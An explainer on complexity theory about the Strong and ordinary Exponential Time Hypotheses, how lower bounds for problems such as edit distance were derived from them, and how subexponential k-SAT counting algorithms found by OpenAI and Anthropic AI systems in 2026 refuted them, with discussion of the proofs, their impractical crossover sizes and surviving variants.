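# The refutation of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and the lower bounds that depended on it

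## What did the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis say, and how did it yield lower bounds?

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a conjecture in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It concerns Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. SETH is roughly the claim that no algorithm for this problem does substantially better in the worst case than trying every choice. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California, San Diego, raised the idea in 1999. For a quarter of a century, researchers used it as a premise to derive that the standard algorithms for comparing strings, measuring distances in networks and many other tasks were close to the best possible. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and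 Anthropic found algorithms that refute both SETH and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is weaker and was more widely trusted.

What becomes of the derived results depends on the exact wording of the two hypotheses and on how the derivations ran.

### Satisfiability and exhaustive search

A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an OR of literals, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses. For example, the formula (x or y or not z) and (not x or z) has two clauses, and setting x and z to true satisfies both. CNF-SAT, or simply SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause of a given CNF formula. The width of a clause is the number of literals in it, and k-SAT is CNF-SAT restricted to formulas whose clauses all have width at most k. 2-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning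 one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the input length. For k ≥ 3, k-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think that no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

Exhaustive search always solves satisfiability. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, and checking each one takes polynomial time, so the search takes 2^n times a polynomial. *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 2013) calls an algorithm that runs in time 2^(μn), for a fixed μ below 1, an exponential improvement. With 100 variables, for example, going from 2^n to 2^(n/2) reduces the number of steps from about 10^30 to about 10^15, which a large computer can manage.

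The conjecture P ≠ NP does not distinguish these cases, since it rules out only polynomial time. It is compatible with 3-SAT needing time 2^n, 2^(n/2), or only 2^(√n), which is about a thousand steps for 100 variables. Researchers who wanted to know whether a particular exponent could be lowered needed a stronger assumption. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *A New Map Traces the Limits of Computation* (2015), Impagliazzo compared SETH to a scalpel and P ≠ NP to a club.

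### The exponents s_k and the two hypotheses

In the late 1990s, researchers lowered the exponent for 3-SAT every year or so, but all their algorithms did worse as the clauses got longer. To study how far the exponent could fall, Impagliazzo and Paturi (1999), in *Complexity of k-SAT*, defined s_k as the infimum of all δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(δn). This is the best exponent that algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Exhaustive search shows that s_k is at most 1, and s_k never decreases as k grows, because every k-SAT formula is also a (k+1)-SAT formula. The values therefore approach a limit, s_∞.

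ETH is the hypothesis that s_3 > 0, which means that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). SETH is the hypothesis that s_∞ = 1, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a width k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

SETH rules out a single fixed saving in the exponent that works for every k. It is compatible with the algorithms, known since the 1980s, that beat 2^n by a fixed factor in the exponent for each individual k. Refuting it therefore required a saving that did not shrink to zero as the clauses grew longer.

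Because s_3 in ETH is an infimum, s_3 = 0 requires only one algorithm for each δ, and Hirsch (2026) points out in *The Exponential-Time Hypothesis* that these algorithms may differ in design and hidden constants. A single algorithm that runs in subexponential time, 2^(o(n)), is a stronger result, and the 2026 algorithms are of this kind.

The main theorem of the 1999 paper is the inequality s_k ≤ (1 − d/k)s_∞, where d is a positive constant that depends on s_∞. The proof first considers formulas with n variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. Flipping any variable spoils that assignment, so every variable has a clause in which it alone supplies the true literal. Once the other variables in that clause have their right values, the clause forces the remaining one. Impagliazzo and Paturi put each variable into a set B with probability 1/k and into a set A otherwise. They calculated that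 the right values for A force, on average, at least n/(ek) of the variables in B, where e is about 2.718. They then replaced the forced variables with expressions in the others, which showed that k-SAT is no harder than a SAT problem with fewer variables and wider clauses. A further argument covers formulas with many solutions.

If ETH holds, k-SAT keeps getting strictly harder as k grows, without end. The theorem does not determine the limit of the exponents, s_∞, and would be equally true if it were 0.9 or 0.5. Impagliazzo and Paturi listed finding evidence, under ETH, that s_∞ = 1 as an open problem, and SETH comes from this question. In their 2013 retrospective, they wrote that the theorem "tempts one to posit" SETH. They also explained that they had called ETH a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because they were agnostic about its truth, though many who later used ETH and SETH were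 less agnostic.

### Why SETH implies ETH

SETH concerns very wide clauses and ETH concerns clauses of width 3, so it is not obvious that SETH implies ETH. 3-SAT might have a subexponential algorithm even if 50-SAT needs close to 2^n time. Ruling this out requires translating k-SAT into 3-SAT, and the textbook method is to split long clauses using new variables. For example, (a or b or c or d) becomes the four clauses (a or y1), (not y1 or b or y2), (not y2 or c or y3) and (not y3 or d). If a, b, c and d are all false, the first three clauses force y1, y2 and y3 to be true in turn, and the last clause fails. If at least one of them is true, some choice of values for the new variables satisfies all four clauses.

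Each clause adds its own new variables, which is a problem because a k-SAT formula may have on the order of n^k clauses. With 100 variables there are more than 62 million possible clauses of width 4, and a formula that uses most of them becomes a 3-SAT formula with well over 100 million variables. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT is useless when the input grows this much.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane removed the obstacle with the sparsification lemma in *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?* (2001). For every k and every ε > 0, there is a constant C such that any k-SAT formula on n variables is equivalent to an OR of at most 2^(εn) k-SAT formulas, each with at most Cn clauses. An algorithm can produce all of these formulas in 2^(εn) time, up to a polynomial factor.

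The algorithm works by branching. It looks for many clauses of equal width that share some literals. Impagliazzo and colleagues call the shared part the heart and the leftover parts the petals. If the heart contains a true literal, the heart can replace all these clauses. If every literal in the heart is false, each clause shrinks to its petal. Both branches make the formula much simpler. When no large family of such clauses remains, no literal occurs in many clauses, so the formula is sparse. The hard part of the proof is showing that any path through the branching takes the petal branch only rarely, which keeps the number of paths below 2^(εn). The original constant C was doubly exponential in k, but in 2006 Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi reduced it to closer to singly exponential in *A Duality between Clause Width and Clause Density for SAT*.

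To see that SETH implies ETH, suppose that ETH is false, so that s_3 = 0. For any width k and any small ε > 0, a k-SAT formula splits into at most 2^(εn) sparse formulas, and cutting up their clauses gives 3-SAT formulas with at most (1 + kC)n variables each. Since s_3 = 0, some 3-SAT algorithm has an exponent as small as ε/(1 + kC), and it solves each of these formulas in time 2^(εn). The total time is 2^(2εn), up to polynomial factors. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, s_k = 0. This holds for every k, so s_∞ is 0 and not 1, and SETH is false too.

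Before October 2026, nobody had proved the converse, that ETH implies SETH, and Impagliazzo and Paturi still listed it as an open question in 2013. It was therefore possible that ETH was true and SETH false, with s_∞ between 0 and 1. Many of the lower bounds would then have survived in a weakened form. The refutation of ETH rules this out, because every exponent s_k is 0.

Calabro and colleagues showed that the best exponents for CNF formulas with at most cn clauses of any width tend, as c grows, to the same limit s_∞ as those for k-SAT as k grows. One direction follows from the sparsification lemma. For the other, take a clause with more than k literals and branch on its first k. Either one of them is true, and a clause of width k can replace the long one, or all are false, and k variables are eliminated. The second case can occur at most n/k times on any path, so for large k the branching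 adds little to the exponent. SETH is therefore equivalent to a statement about formulas with linearly many clauses. This made it convenient to work with, because a reduction from SAT has to account only for the number of clauses and can ignore their width.

### From a reduction to a lower bound

Complexity theorists cannot yet prove unconditionally, for example, that a problem with a well-known quadratic algorithm needs quadratic time. Piotr Indyk of MIT, who with Artūrs Bačkurs derived the best-known bound from SETH, for edit distance, told Quanta Magazine that such proofs are the holy grail of the field and very far off. He and others instead prove conditional lower bounds, which state that a problem has no algorithm faster than a given time if some unproved hypothesis is true. They do this using fine-grained reductions, which translate problem A into problem B so that a polynomial speedup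 for B gives a speedup for A.

Ryan Williams of MIT gave an example to the interviewer Ryan Peterman in *Why You Can Do Better Than “Optimal” On Leetcode & SAT*. The Subset Sum problem asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. A set of 40 numbers has 2^40 subsets, about 1.1 trillion. Dividing the numbers into two halves of 20 and listing all the subset sums of each half gives two lists of 2^20 entries, about a million each. The question is now whether an entry from the first list and an entry from the second add up to the target, a problem called 2SUM. Trying all pairs still takes 2^40 steps. But if the second list is sorted, the missing partner of each entry in the first can be looked up with about 20 comparisons, and the whole job takes a few tens of millions of steps. A quadratic algorithm for 2SUM thus corresponds to exhaustive search for Subset Sum, and any 2SUM algorithm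 that is better than quadratic beats exhaustive search. The classical theory of NP-completeness would never allow a translation that turns 40 numbers into two million, but it works here because only the total running time matters.

Reductions from k-SAT follow the same pattern. One divides the n variables into two halves, lists the N = 2^(n/2) assignments to each half, and encodes them as an input for problem B, whose obvious algorithm takes time N^2. (The standard first stop is a problem about pairs of vectors, Orthogonal Vectors.) Suppose that B has a truly subquadratic algorithm, one with running time N^(2−ε) for some fixed ε above 0. Then k-SAT has an algorithm with running time 2^((1−ε/2)n), and the same ε serves for every k. With 40 variables and an algorithm for B that takes time N^1.5, the trillion steps become a billion. Written out, the argument for a lower bound is this:

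1. For every ε above 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).
2. If B has a truly subquadratic algorithm, then for some ε above 0 there are algorithms that solve k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n) for every k.
3. Therefore B has no truly subquadratic algorithm.

Premise 1 is SETH, and the reduction proves Premise 2 unconditionally. The argument is valid, but we have known since October 2026 that Premise 1 is false, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

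The conclusion may still be true. If A reduces to B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, but a fast algorithm for A does not necessarily give one for B. In the example, a fast algorithm for Subset Sum would not help someone with two arbitrary lists of a million numbers, because the reduction produces only lists of the subset sums of 20 numbers, and hardly any lists have that form. Getting a fast algorithm for B from fast k-SAT algorithms would require a reduction from B to k-SAT that does not enlarge the input too much. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, made the same point two days after OpenAI's announcement in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, writing that the failure of ETH and SETH "doesn't mean their implications are false."

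Premise 2 is now trivially true, because the part after "then" is true regardless of B. But its proof contains a construction that is still valid. If the construction also works when one starts from a satisfiability problem harder than k-SAT, a weaker hypothesis can replace SETH, and the lower bound holds under that hypothesis.

### The grounds for believing SETH

The evidence for SETH was that a series of algorithms all fell short in the same way. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) review these algorithms in their MIT lecture notes, *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, because readers need to know them to understand why people believed the hypothesis.

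The simplest method is branching. A clause with k literals excludes one of the 2^k ways of setting its variables, so an algorithm can pick a shortest clause, try the other 2^k − 1 ways, and repeat. For 3-SAT this gives a running time of 7^(n/3), about 1.91^n. In 1985, Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a more careful version that takes about 1.84^n. For large k, the saving in the exponent is only on the order of n/2^k.

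Uwe Schöning's 1999 method is a random walk. It starts from a random assignment and, as long as some clause is false, picks such a clause and flips one of its variables at random. Any satisfying assignment chosen as the target makes that clause true, so at least one of the clause's variables currently has the wrong value, and for 3-SAT the flip corrects a wrong value with probability at least 1/3. From a start that differs from the target in j variables, the walk reaches the target with probability roughly (1/2)^j. Averaged over all starts, the chance of success is about (3/4)^n, so about (4/3)^n attempts suffice. For general k the same calculation gives (2 − 2/k)^n, an exponent of 0.415 for k = 3, 0.678 for k = 5, 0.848 for k = 10 and 0.986 for k = 100.

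The fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT before 2026 was PPSZ, named after Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane. It goes through the variables in random order and sets each one at random, unless a small group of clauses already forces its value. It takes about 1.307^n time on 3-SAT, according to an analysis by Dominik Scheder. For large k, it saves on the order of n/k in the exponent, which is better than the random walk's saving only by a constant factor.

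Since the late 1990s, the best running time for k-SAT had been of the form 2^(n(1−1/O(k))). Some researchers considered a stronger hypothesis, "Super-SETH", under which a saving on the order of n/k in the exponent is the best possible. Scheder and Navid Talebanfard proved that PPSZ in its usual form cannot do better than this on certain formulas. But their theorem covers only one algorithm, and the rest of the evidence likewise showed only what a few related ideas could achieve.

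There was a further reason to believe ETH. Impagliazzo and colleagues had shown that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would yield subexponential algorithms for every problem in SNP, a logically defined class that includes k-SAT and graph colouring with a fixed number of colours. They found it unlikely that all the problems in so broad a class had such algorithms. The 1999 paper calls this "at least intuitive evidence", and it is hard to see how it could count for more, because the same result means that someone seeking subexponential algorithms for the whole class needs to find only one, for 3-SAT.

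SETH also appealed to researchers because it was useful. Williams told Peterman that believing in SETH makes for a convenient worldview, in which many textbook algorithms are optimal.

### Doubts before 2026

Quanta Magazine reported in 2015 that most complexity theorists assumed SETH was true. Williams was the best-known exception. A slide from his talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, given in about 2014, reads "I believe SETH is false". The next lines concede that this is a minority opinion and add that he has no chance of being proved wrong in his lifetime. He was joking, but proving SETH would also prove P ≠ NP, so only the doubters could realistically hope to be proved right.

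He disbelieved SETH because other NP-complete problems, including Subset Sum, had algorithms that beat exhaustive search by a fixed factor in the exponent, and he saw no reason SAT should be different. His attempts to refute SETH failed, but one led to a faster algorithm for finding shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, and another led to a well-known lower bound for circuits. Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, told Quanta that he thought a refutation "entirely possible".

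Still, hardly anyone expected the refutation. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces a table of the personal probabilities Williams once published for the field's big open questions. Williams, the leading sceptic, gave SETH 25 per cent, but he gave 70 per cent to ETH, the hypothesis that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

A separate worry was that readers would mistake conditional bounds for proven facts. When Bačkurs and Indyk presented their result on edit distance in 2015, the Boston Globe ran the headline "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution That Doesn't Exist." Indyk himself called the result "strong evidence" and allowed that people might weigh it differently. Williams feared that a funding agency might believe the headline and stop paying for work on the problem.

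In his February 2016 letter as editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi saw a "moral hazard" in complexity-theoretic assumptions, because people who get used to the risk of making one find it easier to make a stronger one. He wrote that the only evidence for SETH was that nobody had yet found a good enough algorithm. He added that most of the field's progress over 40 years had come from clever new algorithms, and that if he had to bet, he would bet on seeing more of them before better lower bounds.

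Fortnow replied within days, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He agreed that SETH was a strong assumption and that nobody could be completely confident of it. But he thought computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove it in the near future, so it did point to the extreme hardness of improving on quadratic time for edit distance. The two men disagreed less about the mathematics than about the press, which Fortnow was inclined to forgive. Vardi's bet on the mathematics has proved correct. Fortnow's forecast was also reasonable, since SETH lasted another ten years and eight months. But his inference from that forecast to the extreme hardness of these problems looks weaker now. A refutation seemed remote because of the state of the known SAT algorithms, which was never evidence about edit distance itself.

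By 2026 researchers had used SETH to derive lower bounds for problems of many kinds:

- variants of satisfiability, such as 2-SAT with two extra clauses of arbitrary length
- searching for pairs of vectors, including Orthogonal Vectors, similarity search and the attention computation in language models
- comparing strings, including edit distance and several kinds of pattern matching
- distances in graphs, such as the diameter
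- k-Dominating Set, where one looks for k points of a graph that together neighbour all the others
- NP-hard problems on graphs that resemble a path or a tree

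## How was SETH refuted?

Two AI systems refuted SETH independently and at almost the same time. According to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of the language model Claude found the core algorithm on October 16, 2026, without human input, after producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's paper first appeared on October 17 and was revised on October 25, according to Dias and Lima's *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026). OpenAI announced the result on October 26, and Anthropic published its paper the next day.

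Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People must still judge whether the formal statement means what its writers intended. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider examined this for OpenAI's version and concluded in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses a subexponential bound. Fortnow reported on the blog *Computational Complexity* that Impagliazzo and Paturi, who originated SETH, and Williams, its leading sceptic, would study the proof together with OpenAI.

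Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof by October 28, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an elementary one in late November.

### The theorem

OpenAI proved that for every fixed k, a deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, using polynomial space and time

(n+m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

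The constants hidden in both O's depend on k. Because √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to 0 and the exponent is o(n). Therefore s_k = 0 for every k, and both ETH and SETH are false.

When the number of clauses is at most a constant times n, the log log n factor disappears and the running time is 2^(O(n/√(log n))), up to polynomial factors. Anthropic's bounds have the same form. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives them as 2^(O(k²n log log n/√(log n))) for n variables and 2^(O(km/√(log m))) for m clauses.

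The Lean version of OpenAI's theorem has a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. The weaker bound still refutes SETH, since the exponent is still o(n). OpenAI's main text also reaches the weaker bound, by interpolation, and an appendix reaches the sharper one by a different method.

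### Preparing the formula

The interpolation algorithm counts satisfying assignments without searching for one, whereas the algorithms that had supported the belief in SETH all search. It treats the count as one value of a polynomial and works it out from the polynomial's behaviour at other points, where the calculation is easier. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook lists the four ingredients of Kintali's simplified proof: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. The account below follows this order and takes its details from Dias and Lima, who explain OpenAI's original version.

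Sparsification splits a k-SAT formula into at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with linearly many clauses. To count satisfying assignments by adding up the counts for these formulas, an algorithm must ensure that no assignment satisfies two of them. The branching can guarantee this by making the heart, the part shared by a group of clauses, true in one branch and false in the other.

The next step limits how often a variable occurs. If x occurs in five clauses, the algorithm replaces it with five copies, x1 to x5, one for each clause, and adds the clauses (not x1 or x2), (not x2 or x3) and so on, ending with (not x5 or x1). If any copy is true, these clauses force the next one to be true, and so on round the circle. All five copies therefore have the same value in every satisfying assignment, and the number of satisfying assignments does not change. Each copy occurs three times, once in an original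 clause and twice in the circle. A formula with Cn clauses of width k contains at most kCn literals, so the number of variables grows only by a constant factor.

Clauses with more than three literals also need splitting. OpenAI splits them using new variables, each equal to the OR of two others, so the values of the old variables determine those of the new ones. The textbook method would change the number of satisfying assignments, because its new variables can often take several values for the same values of the old ones.

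### Deforming the formula until it falls apart

Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is much easier when the formula splits into parts that share no variables. If half the clauses of a formula with 100 variables used only the first 50 variables, and the other half only the last 50, one could count the satisfying assignments of each half and multiply the two counts. This would take 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not split this way. However one divides the variables of a typical random formula into groups, a large share of the clauses contain variables from different groups.

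The algorithm therefore changes the formula gradually and tracks how the count changes. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause (x or not y or z) corresponds to 1 − (1−x)·y·(1−z), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The product of these expressions over all clauses is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so summing it over all 2^n assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments.

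Now one can replace a variable with a mixture of variables that depends on a number T, and do so in just one clause. Dias and Lima illustrate this with the clauses (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3). Five of the eight assignments satisfy both: the four in which x2 is true, and the one in which x2 is false and the other two are true. The clauses share x2, so the formula does not split into independent parts. They replace x2 with (1−T)·x2 + T·x3 in the second clause only.

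The first clause is true for three of the four choices of x1 and x2. If x3 = 1, the second expression is 1, so these three choices contribute 3 in total. If x3 = 0, the second expression is (1−T)·x2, so the two choices with x2 = 1 contribute 1−T each. The sum is therefore 3 + 2(1−T) = 5 − 2T for every T.

At T = 0 the total is 5, the true count. At T = 1 the second clause has become (x3 or x3), which no longer contains x2. The formula therefore splits into a clause on x1 and x2, with three satisfying assignments, and a clause on x3, with one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T, so its value and slope at T = 1 determine it everywhere. The slope is −2, so the total at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5. Between T = 0 and T = 1 the total is not a count of anything, but the algorithm needs only the curve.

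A real formula requires many such replacements at once. Each occurrence of a variable becomes a weighted sum of variables, where the weights are polynomials in T of degree at most R. There are at most 3n occurrences, so the total is a polynomial in T of degree at most 3nR. This step corresponds to Kintali's spectral replacement. OpenAI's construction uses weights such that, at p special values of T, the formula nearly separates into r groups of at most 2n/r variables each.

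Replacement makes the groups nearly independent, but it cannot remove every link between them. A link disappears at a given value of T only if the weight of the original variable is 0 there. This weight is a polynomial of degree R that equals 1 at T = 0, so it is 0 for at most R values of T. Where links remain, the construction lets a clause depend on another group only through a few summary numbers, such as how many variables in that group are true. Fixing these numbers makes the groups independent, so the algorithm goes through every combination of their values, multiplies the groups' results for each combination, and adds up the products.

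### Why the exponent shrinks

The remaining task is interpolation, which means recovering a polynomial from some of its values. A polynomial of degree d is determined by d+1 pieces of information, which can be values or derivatives. With p values of T and degree 3nR, the algorithm needs about q = 3nR/p derivatives at each. These derivatives take a lot of computation because the formula separates into parts for the two groups of variables only exactly at the special value. In the small example, the rate at which the second clause changes depends on x3 − x2, which involves both groups. The algorithm handles this with inclusion–exclusion over all sets of at most q variables.

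The work at one special value of T is then the product of three numbers. M is the number of summaries, and D limits the size of their coefficients.

| Task | Number of cases | Exponent divided by n, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Computing derivatives | sets of at most q variables, with 2^j cases for a set of size j | (R/p)·log(p/R) |
| Fixing the summaries | (2D+1)^M | (M/n)·log D |
| Counting within a group | 2^(2n/r) | 1/r |

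Smaller groups require more summaries, and fewer values of T require more derivatives at each, so the difficulty is keeping all three terms small at once. OpenAI's construction sets R to about √(log n), p to about log n/log log n, and r to about √(log n)/(log log n)². It needs about n/(r log n) summaries, and D is at most a small power of n, so log D is at most a fraction of log n. Substituting these values into the last column gives (log log n)²/√(log n) in each row, up to constants. The total exponent is therefore n(log log n)²/√(log n), as in the Lean theorem.

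Formulas with many clauses complicate the argument, because a smaller ε in the sparsification lemma means denser formulas and hence more copies of variables. Simply combining the steps above gives a weaker exponent for general k-SAT, n(log log n)^(k+1)/(log n)^(1/(2k)). For 3-SAT, this has the sixth root of log n in the denominator instead of the square root. The bound is still subexponential for every k, so even this version refutes SETH. OpenAI gets the better exponent by replacing the clauses with parity checks built from error-correcting codes. These checks are equations about whether the number of false clauses in a short list is even.

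Kintali, like O'Donnell, gave up the best bound for simplicity. Kintali proved that for every fixed ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(εn), up to a polynomial factor whose degree depends on ε. This is exactly the statement that s_3 = 0.

### Anthropic's route through tensor networks

Anthropic's algorithm and the one in OpenAI's appendix both start from a tensor network, which is a graph with a bit on every edge and a table of weights at every vertex. Contracting the network means multiplying the weights at all vertices for each choice of bits, then adding up the products. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) describes how to build such a network from a list of constraints. Each constraint gets a vertex whose weight is 1 if the bits on its edges satisfy it and 0 otherwise. Each variable gets a vertex whose weight is 1 if all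 its edges carry the same bit and 0 otherwise. The contraction is then the number of satisfying assignments.

Trying every setting of the bits would take exponential time, so the running time depends on the order and manner of contraction. Anthropic's algorithm first groups the network into K large nodes, with each pair sharing a string of λ bits. Majdoddin calls the resulting problem a clique sum. To solve a clique sum with g² nodes, the algorithm arranges the nodes in a g × g grid and tries to merge each row, or each column, into a single node.

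The obstacle is the diagonal strings. In any rectangle of the grid, the two diagonals cross, and each links different rows and different columns. If the two strings are kept unchanged, they take 2λ bits whether one merges rows or columns, or 4λ over the two directions. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the condition that both ends of each string agree as a signed sum of simpler functions. Each of these functions takes only about 2.83λ bits over the two directions, a factor of √2 less. The algorithm goes through all choices of functions and, for each choice, merges in the direction that takes fewer bits. This leaves g nodes, which it groups into larger ones before repeating the procedure.

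The square root in the running time comes from this recursion. Going up one level roughly squares the number of nodes K, so log K doubles, while the exponent per bit falls by a factor of about √2. The exponent per bit is therefore proportional to 1/√(log K). For a formula with m clauses, K can be as large as m^(1/9), so log K can be as large as (log m)/9. This gives a running time of 2^(O(km/√(log m))). The extra log log n factor in the bound for n variables is the logarithm of the number of clauses per variable after sparsification.

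### The elementary proof

According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), Mazor and Pass describe their proof as an "alternative elementary and self-contained proof". It is 18 pages long, compared with about 60 for OpenAI's. Kintali had simplified OpenAI's argument, but Mazor and Pass replaced it with a different one. AI also contributed less to this proof than to the original refutations. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and turn sketches into formal proofs, but they attribute the main ideas to themselves.

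Because Lean has checked the theorem, a second or third proof adds little certainty, but it does make the theorem easier to understand. That may be what complexity theorists most need with a result this unexpected.

### How large would a formula have to be?

The fraction log log n/√(log n) tends to 0 very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 0.97 for n = 2^20, 0.66 for n = 2^100 and 0.13 for n = 2^10000. Between 16 and 65,536 variables it is above 1, which makes the bound worse than exhaustive search. For 2^20 variables, about a million, the new algorithm would reduce the number of steps from 2^1,048,576 to roughly 2^1,013,000. On 3-SAT, PPSZ already takes about 2^405,000 steps. The new bound would beat PPSZ only above about 2^560 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

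But the hidden constant is not 1. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI does, Dias and Lima calculated that OpenAI's general bound beats exhaustive search only beyond about 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, 10^126 if it is 3, and 10^3517 if it is 10. They then worked out from the appendix that the actual constant is about 600,000 for random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, the density at which random formulas go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. For such formulas, the proof guarantees no gain over exhaustive search until log₂ n exceeds 5.3 × 10^11.

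Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithms do anything other than exhaustive search. The algorithm in the appendix tries all assignments whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, because its recursion starts only above that size. For the algorithm in the main text, the limit is about 2^(10^10) variables.

Anthropic's algorithm does better, but not by enough to matter. According to the end of Appendix A in Anthropic's paper, the bound for formulas with as many clauses as variables beats trying all assignments only when log m exceeds 8000, where m is the number of clauses. This comparison is generous, because much faster algorithms than exhaustive search exist for such sparse formulas. Majdoddin puts the crossover with the best known counting algorithms at 2^33858 clauses for these formulas, and at about 2^552000 for formulas with 4.26 clauses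 per variable. For 3-SAT in general, it is 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables.

Majdoddin then tightened the argument wherever possible, which lowered the three figures to about 2^420, 2^10800 and 2^(8.6 × 10^9), the last of which is an estimate. Further tightening will not make the method usable, because Majdoddin proved that, counting only the main term of the running time, no algorithm with the same grid structure can gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

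OpenAI's methods fall outside that theorem, but Dias and Lima found a limit for the simpler form of interpolation, in which the algorithm handles every clause directly. Each weight can vanish at only a few values of T, so few links disappear at some special value. On random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, the running time is therefore at least 2^(c√n) for some constant c > 0. This limit leaves a lot of room for improvement, since an algorithm that took time 2^(√n) would transform practical SAT solving. It also does not apply to the parity checks or the tensor network. Still, the known proofs do not suggest an algorithm that anyone could run, and finding one would probably require a new idea.

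None of this restores the lower bounds, because SETH and the bounds researchers derived from it were claims about all sufficiently large n. People can still use SETH as a rule of thumb that nobody will solve hard formulas of realistic size much faster than before, but they can't use that rule to prove a theorem about edit distance.

### Variants of SETH that fall too

Over the years researchers had introduced versions of SETH that made stronger or different claims, either to derive more from them or to be safer against surprises. An algorithm that used random choices, or that only decided whether a formula was satisfiable, would have left some of these standing. The 2026 algorithms are deterministic and count solutions, so the following versions are false as well:

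- Counting SETH, on which counting the satisfying assignments of k-SAT formulas takes close to 2^n time as k grows. Many thought this safer than SETH, because counting is at least as hard as deciding.
- Parity SETH, which makes the same claim about deciding whether the number of satisfying assignments is odd. The last binary digit of the count answers this.
- Nondeterministic SETH, on which even an algorithm that may guess a proof and then check it cannot confirm in time 2^((1−ε)n), for every k, that an unsatisfiable k-SAT formula is unsatisfiable. (Researchers used it to argue that certain problems have no reduction from SAT.) A deterministic algorithm that finds a count of zero has confirmed this without any guess.
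- Non-uniform SETH, which allows the algorithm up to 2^((1−ε)n) bits of advice that depend only on n. An algorithm can ignore the advice.
- The basic quantum form, QSETH, on which no quantum algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n/2) for every k. The exponent has n/2 because Grover's quantum search needs only about the square root of the number of trials. Quantum computers can also run ordinary algorithms, and 2^(o(n)) is far below 2^(n/2). The non-uniform version of QSETH falls for the same reason.

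All these hypotheses concern k-SAT with k fixed. The algorithms do not extend to CNF-SAT with clauses of unlimited width, and hypotheses about that problem have not been refuted.

*Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (Deshpande and Mishra, 2026), dated November 11, still assumed QSETH after the refutation. It considers k lists, each of n vectors of zeros and ones, and the problem of deciding whether one can choose a vector from each list so that no coordinate is 1 in all k of them. Assuming QSETH, the paper showed that a quantum computer would need about n^(k/2) steps to solve this problem for k ≥ 3. Its reduction from k-SAT is unaffected, but the lower bound relied on QSETH and no longer follows.

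## Which satisfiability problems may still need exhaustive search?

The 2026 algorithms take subexponential time on k-SAT when k is fixed. Many of the reductions from k-SAT also work for formulas with very long clauses, and some work for circuits. If satisfiability for one of these harder classes still needs close to 2^n time, the lower bounds that follow from it still hold.

### Linearly many clauses

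Like k-SAT, CNF-SAT with at most cn clauses of any width, for constant c, does not need exhaustive search. Its best exponent rises towards s_∞ as c grows, and s_∞ is now known to be 0, so the exponent is 0 for every c.

The width reduction behind this branches on the first k literals of each long clause. It comes from an algorithm by Rainer Schuler that Calabro and colleagues recast as a reduction from SAT to k-SAT. For a formula with m clauses, the branching has at most about (e(1 + mk/n))^(n/k) paths. For m = 10n, this is about 2^(0.114n) when k = 100 and 2^(0.015n) when k = 1000. Each path ends in a k-SAT formula that takes subexponential time to solve, and increasing k makes the constant in the exponent of the number of paths as small as one likes.

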